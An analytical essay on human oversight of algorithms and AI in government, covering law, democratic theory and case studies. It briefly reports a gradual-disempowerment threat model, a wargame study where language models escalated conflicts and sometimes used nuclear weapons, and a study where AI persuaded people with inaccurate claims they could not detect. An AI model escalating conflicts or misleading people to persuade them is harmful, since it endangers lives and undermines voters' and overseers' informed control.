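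The death of Elaine Herzberg shows how this can happen. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed her as she crossed a road in Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to sit behind the wheel and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. American investigators found that Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving and had done too little to keep drivers attentive. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly at fault, but Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that rarely needs intervention, which people are known to do badly.

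In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green objects to oversight rules in general. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that rely on human oversight. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Green argues that most research suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because an agency can justify adopting a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, then blame that official when it fails. In 2025 he gave a simpler reason why oversight fails, which is that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

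Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned human review works, and the public would have to be able to examine and approve this justification first. If the algorithm violates basic rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with human review. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency. But the proposal depends on full and honest paperwork, which the cabinet that approved Robodebt did not get, so publishing the justification is as important as writing it.

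His claim about what people can do is a little too sweeping. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied workers who screen calls about child abuse, while a technical fault was making their software show some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They could compare the score with the caller's account and other records, which a reviewer who sees only a score cannot do.

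### What European law requires

European law depends heavily on human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Huq used as his starting point, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents, but it must then let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human being intervene. A law can also authorise automated decisions if it includes safeguards. (A separate directive covers police and criminal courts.)

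The word "solely" creates a loophole, since a company could add an employee who clicks "approve". Data protection authorities have tried to close it with guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture does not count.

A German bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's leading credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained the general method but kept the details secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

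In this ruling, the court considered what happens in practice rather than who signs the decision. It did not specify how strong the influence has to be. In the SCHUFA case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time, but the Dane County judge went against a quarter of the recommendations, so a tool like the one used there might well fall outside the rule. The ruling doesn't ban credit scores, because the exceptions in Article 22 still apply.

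The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include those used to assess whether someone qualifies for a loan or public benefits and those that help judges interpret facts and law. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard the output or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

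These duties cover most of the conditions for a real decision, but they set no minimum time for each case and don't protect a reviewer who often disagrees. They also require the means of oversight without requiring proof that oversight reduces mistakes, which is Green's complaint. They are not yet in force, because an amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that safety law already regulates.

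### Can better design rescue the reviewer?

Defenders of human review can reply that most of this evidence concerns badly designed review. One improvement is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that people followed wrong recommendations less often under this and similar measures than when they were given explanations, although they disliked the most effective measures. Another improvement is to show recommendations only where they help. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that the best such policy for Dane County was to show them only for defendants with high scores and a warning about violence, which would have lowered the judge's error rate by about one percentage point. A court could also allow only judges with a good record of overruling recommendations to do so, but it would need years of data on each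 judge, and many judges would see the restriction as an attack on their independence.

A more ambitious idea is to let the machine do only what can't hurt anyone. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes such a rule for humanitarian aid. Software may put families in a queue for human review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own". Nowak reasons that wrongly denying a family aid is much worse than sending an official on an unnecessary trip. In his system, people choose how much weight each criterion gets, can veto any result and can ask why a family ranked where it did.

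The rule works well if reviewers reach the end of the queue. A machine error then makes a family wait longer, and a person makes every refusal. But aid agencies need a queue because they can't help everyone. Suppose 10,000 families apply, there is money for 3,000, and reviewers have time to read 4,000 files from the top. The other 6,000 families will get nothing, although neither the software nor a person has rejected them. Reviewers can remove families near the top who don't need help, but they never see the file of a desperate family that the software wrongly put in 9,000th place, so they can't move it up.

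Such mistakes are common. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used mobile phone data to find the poorest 29% of people, and missed 53% of them in the countryside. Most of the government's alternatives were worse, so this is not a reason to abandon the software. But it means that the families the rule is supposed to protect are often the ones no reviewer will meet. If a European authority used such a queue, a court that followed the reasoning in SCHUFA could treat a low place in it as a decision, because a low place determines the outcome almost as surely as a poor credit score does.

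Nowak accepts that human oversight guarantees nothing, and his model was trained only on an invented population. In three of four real household surveys, its scores agreed fairly well with a standard measure of how well families ate, but that measure is also one of the inputs to the score. An agency trying the rule could fix its main weakness by having reviewers read a random sample of files from the bottom of the queue. If they read 300 of the 6,000 files there and found 60 families in greater need than some who were getting help, there would probably be about 1,200 such families among the 6,000. Someone would then have to decide whether to change the weights, pay for more reviewers or leave those families without aid.

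## Should war, law and government stay under human decision?

Setting the weights in an aid queue is a larger decision than assessing one family's file, because the weights affect every family. A decision is one of society's largest if it binds everyone, as a tax law does, if it is hard to reverse, as going to war is, or if it settles which aims a society pursues, such as whether prisons exist to punish or to reform. A bail order is small by this standard because it binds one person and another judge can reverse it next week, but a law setting how much risk every judge should accept is large. A small decision can also become large through repetition, as averaging incomes did when Robodebt applied it to hundreds of thousands of people.

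The usual argument for leaving decisions about war, law and government to people assumes that whoever understands fairness best should make them. That assumption is doubtful even when the choice is only among people.

### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American philosopher David Estlund replies to experts who think their knowledge entitles them to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dentist may know that her neighbour's children eat too many sweets, but that doesn't give her the right to take the sweets from his cupboards.

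Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, restates the argument for rule by experts (epistocracy) that Estlund wants to defeat:

1. We should judge the legitimacy of public decision-making by outcomes that are good whatever procedure produces them.
2. In any society, some people know better than others what those outcomes are.
3. If so, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
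4. Therefore it is more likely to be legitimate when authority lies with an elite.

The second premise is hard to deny, since nobody thinks all citizens are equally wise. Estlund rejects the third. He argues that a government may force people to obey only if it can justify this in terms that every reasonable person could accept, and reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. Suppose a country gave graduates extra votes, as John Stuart Mill once proposed. Graduates may know more economics, but they are also richer than average and may share prejudices that nobody has yet identified. A cleaner who has reasonable grounds for doubt can object to their extra votes without having to prove that they are prejudiced.

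Democracy also forces people to obey laws they voted against. Estlund answers that equal votes don't rank any citizen's judgement above another's, so there is no ranking for anyone to reject. He adds that democratic decisions must tend to be better than random ones, because otherwise a country could decide just as well by tossing a coin. In his theory, results therefore matter, but good results aren't enough to give anyone authority.

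Nobody can score a machine's answers about values the way they can score its forecasts. A citizen can therefore reasonably doubt that a machine knows better than she does which deaths her country should accept in a war, just as the cleaner can doubt the graduates.

Another argument for democracy is about the relations between citizens. One version is Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's demand that judges and defendants could change places. Democratic legitimacy doesn't seem to require this of every official, since an immigration judge can't change places with the people she judges. The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues more generally that people have a complaint when they are subordinate to another person, and that equal votes help prevent this. Taken strictly, his argument counts less against rule by a machine than against rule by a king, because a machine is not a person. But somebody trains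 the machine, sets its aims and can switch it off, and that person or company would rank above everyone else. Democratic legitimacy seems to require that citizens can remove those who hold power over them, including the people who control a machine.

### The threat of algocracy

Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. A tax office that uses software to select people for audit is already partly algocratic, and the amount of human control can vary. With a human "in the loop", the software selects people only when an official asks. With a human "on the loop", it works through the records constantly and issues recommendations or even court summonses, which officials can stop. With the human "out of the loop", it does everything without officials.

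Danaher separates two worries about such systems. One is that governments collect and use people's data secretly, which is mainly a privacy problem. He is more concerned about opacity, where people cannot understand how a system reaches its results. If its reasoning is too complex to explain in human language, an official overseeing the system will struggle to question it.

Danaher argues that opacity can make even a good decision less legitimate, because legitimacy depends on procedure as well as results. If only results mattered, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever this produced more accurate verdicts. A respectful process is also not enough if it plainly leads to bad decisions. A good procedure lets the people it affects understand it and contribute to it, and opaque software makes both harder. Danaher thinks it would be wrong to resist such software altogether, because society would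 lose the better decisions it can bring. But he doubts that people can keep up with it, and his conclusion is pessimistic.

Few citizens understand how a central bank forecasts inflation, yet most people accept its decisions, which weakens the argument against using opaque systems in government. Opacity seems to do harm mainly by preventing people from contesting decisions and holding officials accountable. A person who can't find out why the state refused her benefits can't challenge the refusal, and voters who can't tell who caused a failure don't know whom to remove. A government could limit this harm by publishing a system's error rates, giving courts access to its records and keeping a minister responsible for it.

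Using a machine to write a law doesn't always make the law opaque, either. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed a law that stopped the city charging residents for stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written the text. He should have told his colleagues, but they could read the law before voting on it, and the council could repeal it. Danaher's worry applies better to a law so long that only a machine could check what it does.

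### Judging governments by results

Danaher says he is not sure that anyone judges legitimacy by results alone, but the philosopher Richard Arneson has defended this view of democracy. Arneson argues that voters exercise power over other people, and that nobody has a right to such power unless it leads to the best results. On this view, citizens would have no complaint if a machine governed them better than they could govern themselves. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the belief that humanity will or should hand control of its future to AI "handoverism", a term that fits this reasoning.

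The case for machine decisions is strongest where human politics fails predictably. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra reported that American voters rewarded presidents' parties for spending on disaster relief but not on disaster preparation. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage. A president who wants his party to win therefore has a reason to neglect flood defences, and replacing him won't help if his successor faces the same voters. A machine that doesn't depend on votes could direct the money to where it saves the most.

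Democracies have found a partial remedy for such failures. Many parliaments set an inflation target and let an independent central bank choose the interest rate, because politicians are tempted to cut rates before an election. A parliament could similarly give a machine control of the flood budget, but it would first have to decide how much a life saved in 2050 counts compared with one saved today. This is a good argument for letting machines choose the means to an agreed aim when people can measure success, but a much weaker one for letting them choose the aim, because people need an aim before they can judge which government's results are better.

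Anyone who judges by results also has to consider what happens when a ruler governs badly. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press had suffered a major famine, partly, he argued, because governments that let people starve lose elections. A machine might govern well for twenty years and then badly after a faulty update. If citizens had given up the power to replace it, the good years would not have justified that loss.

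### Hidalgo's software representatives

In a 2018 talk, the physicist César Hidalgo suggested giving citizens more say by letting each of them have a software agent that learns their views and votes for them on each bill. Nobody has time to read every bill, and people who vote for a party get its whole programme, including the parts they dislike. Citizens could choose how to train their agents and could correct or overrule them.

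In 2024 Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo tested part of the idea with proposals from the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Language models trained on some of people's choices between proposals predicted their other choices better than simply assuming that everyone supports whatever their own side proposes. This is encouraging, though that assumption is a weak baseline.

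The accuracy the agents would need depends on whether their mistakes favour one side. Suppose 55% of citizens support a bill. If each agent has an 80% chance of voting as its owner would, whichever side the owner is on, the bill gets 44% of the vote from supporters and 9% from opponents, and passes with 53%. Now suppose opponents' agents make no mistakes, but 10% of supporters' agents wrongly vote no. The agents are right for 94.5% of citizens, yet the bill fails with 49.5%. A company that supplied most of the agents could cause this bias by accident or on purpose.

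Even a perfect prediction of someone's vote can't replace the vote itself, for the same reason that a surgeon can't replace a patient's consent with a prediction of it. People also change their minds when they hear objections. The Habermas Machine at least lets participants criticise its drafts, whereas an agent that learns only from its owner's past views could keep voting for opinions she would have given up. Hidalgo's idea seems safest as a source of advice that a citizen or an elected representative could read before voting.

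### *Magnifica Humanitas*

The Catholic Church has also asked who chooses a machine's values. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), Pope Leo XIV (2026) argues that someone must answer for it when a system excludes people. If a bank's program refuses a woman a loan, she can't hold the program to account. Unless the bank names a person who is responsible for the decision, nobody has to defend it to her.

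The pope's other argument is that making AI itself more moral is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few", and he calls for public debate about it. According to Catholic Herald's *Pope invokes justice to combat ‘anti-human vision’ in AI encyclical* (2026), he also holds that AI is not a neutral tool, so its design matters as well as its use, and that it tends to increase the power of those who already have it. His objection to a few people determining AI's morality would still apply to a machine that reasoned well about morality. Suppose engineers trained it to give liberty much more weight than equality, and it applied these weights perfectly. The people who live under its decisions could still object that they had no say in choosing the weights.

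Some of the encyclical rests on theology, such as the Church's social teaching that every person has dignity because God made human beings in his image. Someone who doesn't believe in God may reject that reason, though they could reach a similar conclusion through recognition respect. The arguments about accountability and power need no religious premise. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told a summit in Delhi that the future of AI must not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires". The pope doesn't put Catholic doctrine to a vote, as an atheist could point out, but people can leave the Church far more easily than they can avoid a system that their government, bank and employer all use.

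Public debate about a machine's values is possible on a small scale. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a language model, and Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting rules. The participants had no power to make Anthropic use their rules in its products, and the pope's objection would remain until a public body had that power.

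### Losing control without deciding to

In December 2026 Will Marshall, a co-founder of the satellite company Planet, warned that key decisions across global society might soon pass from humans to machines (Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*). There may never be a moment when somebody hands them over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence over society step by step, without a hostile machine or any single breakthrough.

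It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that treats its people badly enough may face strikes, unpaid taxes or soldiers who refuse to shoot. If machines do most of the work, most tax may come from a few companies that own them, and software won't refuse an order out of sympathy for a crowd. Citizens could still vote, but the government would have less reason to fear them.

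Each step in handing decisions to machines could look sensible. A ministry uses a machine to draft rules faster, then needs another to check them because there are so many. A minister who insists on reading everything falls behind her colleagues, and a country that slows down may fall behind its rivals. Problems in one part of society can also weaken the remedies in another. Companies that grow rich from automation can fund lobbying against rules on it, and machines that write the news can affect what voters think of those rules. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this could end in an existential catastrophe, by which they mean a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future.

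Critics doubt that people must lose control to machines. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) accepts that machines will become far more intelligent than people, but denies that this determines who governs. Legislators can give up some efficiency to protect people's freedom, and the economy ultimately depends on what people value.

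Countries that rely on oil revenue offer some evidence, because their governments also depend less on taxing ordinary workers. Many are dictatorships, which fits the warning. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when a government needs its citizens' labour less. This is only an analogy, because AI might do the work of civil servants, judges and journalists, which oil cannot.

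### Can machines win the argument?

Voters can keep their formal power while machines influence how they use it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how persuasive AI and skilled people are. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a language model trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

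| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing, and they could win £1,000. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, it still beat them by 4.1 points. In another experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus, and the AI raised donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

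The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

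If most of the claims were true, this could be good for democracy, since voters ought to change their minds when they learn something. But participants were bad at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied had almost no relation to how much of what the persuader said was inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The people who build and instruct the models therefore have a large influence on whether such persuasion informs or misleads voters. They can also decide which positions a model will refuse to argue for, which would matter even if every campaign used the same model.

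When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation in spring is therefore unlikely to decide an autumn election, but one on the evening before the vote might matter more, and so might daily conversations. Participants were also paid to spend about 14 minutes on each conversation, longer than most voters would give a campaign's chatbot.

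Ministers may be more exposed to machine persuasion than voters are, because they might consult a machine every day about matters they have no time to check. If the machine gave a minister 37 claims in favour of a policy and a human adviser had time to give only a few against it, her decision could be less independent than it appears.

### Nuclear and autonomous weapons

The decision to use nuclear weapons is the one governments have gone furthest to reserve for people. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over it. This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it gave neither country a way to check whether the other complied. It also left open how far machines may detect attacks, summarise the evidence or recommend a response.

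Those uses matter because a leader may have only minutes to decide. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. The satellites had detected sunlight on clouds, not missiles. As in Meehl's broken-leg example, Petrov used a fact that the system did not take into account. His decision shows why a nuclear state needs people who can doubt a warning as well as people authorised to launch. But he later said he had been far from certain, and one lucky call doesn't show that officers usually make the right one.

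There is also some reason to distrust machines as advisers in a crisis. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of invented countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The models are now old and no people played for comparison, so the study is a reason to test current systems but doesn't show how they would behave.

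Governments agree much less about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human control. Starting a war is clearly one of society's largest decisions, but shooting down an incoming missile usually isn't, and there may be no time for a person to decide. The machine's errors can still be grave. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries, which relied heavily on automation, shot down two allied aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen. Human operators were involved, but they had only seconds to review what the machine recommended.

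Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Before its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

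The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules at once. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour is unpredictable and on those that target people directly, with limits on the rest. It also pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

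Some observers and former military officials think that governments should be ready to start again outside this framework, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Countries did so for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and quickly agreed on bans. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. A ban on autonomous weapons without these three countries would put pressure on them and protect some civilians, but it would leave the most capable armies free to decide how much control a person keeps.

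### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Diella had started as a virtual assistant on a government website. Rama said it would award all public contracts and free them of corruption, as Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reported, but his government gave no details of who would oversee it. The appeal to results was serious, because corruption in Albanian procurement is an old problem and an AI system has no relatives to favour.

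The claim was soon scaled back. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes that procurement would not be left to Diella alone, and Rama himself later said that it takes no final decisions. So the first "AI minister" appears to be a tool that processes data for officials, despite its title.

Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* reports that a court case then led to house arrest for the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella. Prosecutors alleged that members of a wider group had committed offences that included rigging public tenders and intimidating a businessman into withdrawing from one. These are accusations, and they don't show that anyone tampered with Diella. But they show why a machine's lack of relatives is little protection against corruption, since officials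 choose its data, write its instructions and can ignore its results.

Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud. The actress Anila Bisha has had no difficulty finding people and institutions to sue over Diella's face and voice. She had allowed the government to use hers for the website's assistant, but she says the contract did not cover a minister. Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»* reports that she is suing the prime minister, the cabinet, the agency and a private company. The government calls the claim absurd. Whoever is right, a contractor who unfairly lost a tender should also be able to sue the people and institutions behind Diella.

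### Would people accept rule by AI?

Many people say they would give machines some political power. In 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain surveyed 2,769 people in 11 countries. Among the Europeans, 51% supported replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of people in Britain opposed the idea. The question didn't specify how the algorithm would work or who would control it, so many respondents may have been expressing annoyance with politicians more than trust in machines.

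People gave more cautious answers in an experiment that described the alternatives. In a study published in 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 Germans to assess different ways of making decisions in the European Union. Participants considered the existing institutions the most democratic. They rated politicians and AI deciding together about as highly as politicians alone for process and results, but tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. Both studies came before most people had used a chatbot, and opinions may have changed since.

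A majority vote would not settle whether a machine should hold power permanently. Voters can lend power to a machine for five years and take it back if they are disappointed. If they gave it power permanently, they would also be deciding for citizens who are still children, who could never vote to undo the decision.

John Palfrey, the president of the MacArthur Foundation, gives another reason for caution in his late-2026 essay *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer*. He argues that AI is good at recognising patterns but cannot decide which questions are worth asking or what kind of future people should build. As a claim about ability, this is open to challenge, because language models already propose questions and recommend aims when asked, and Palfrey offers no test that would show their proposals to be worse than a politician's.

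Palfrey's better argument is that democracy depends on citizens doing some of the thinking. They have to vote, attend school board meetings and argue at dinner, and he fears that democracy will stop working if they replace their own informed opinions with a machine's answers. That would be moral deference by a whole electorate. Citizens can still use AI under this argument. A voter who asks a chatbot what a new tax would cost, checks the answer and argues about it with her brother is doing what Palfrey wants. But her brother may copy the chatbot's recommendation onto his ballot, and the officials who count the votes won't be able to tell the difference.
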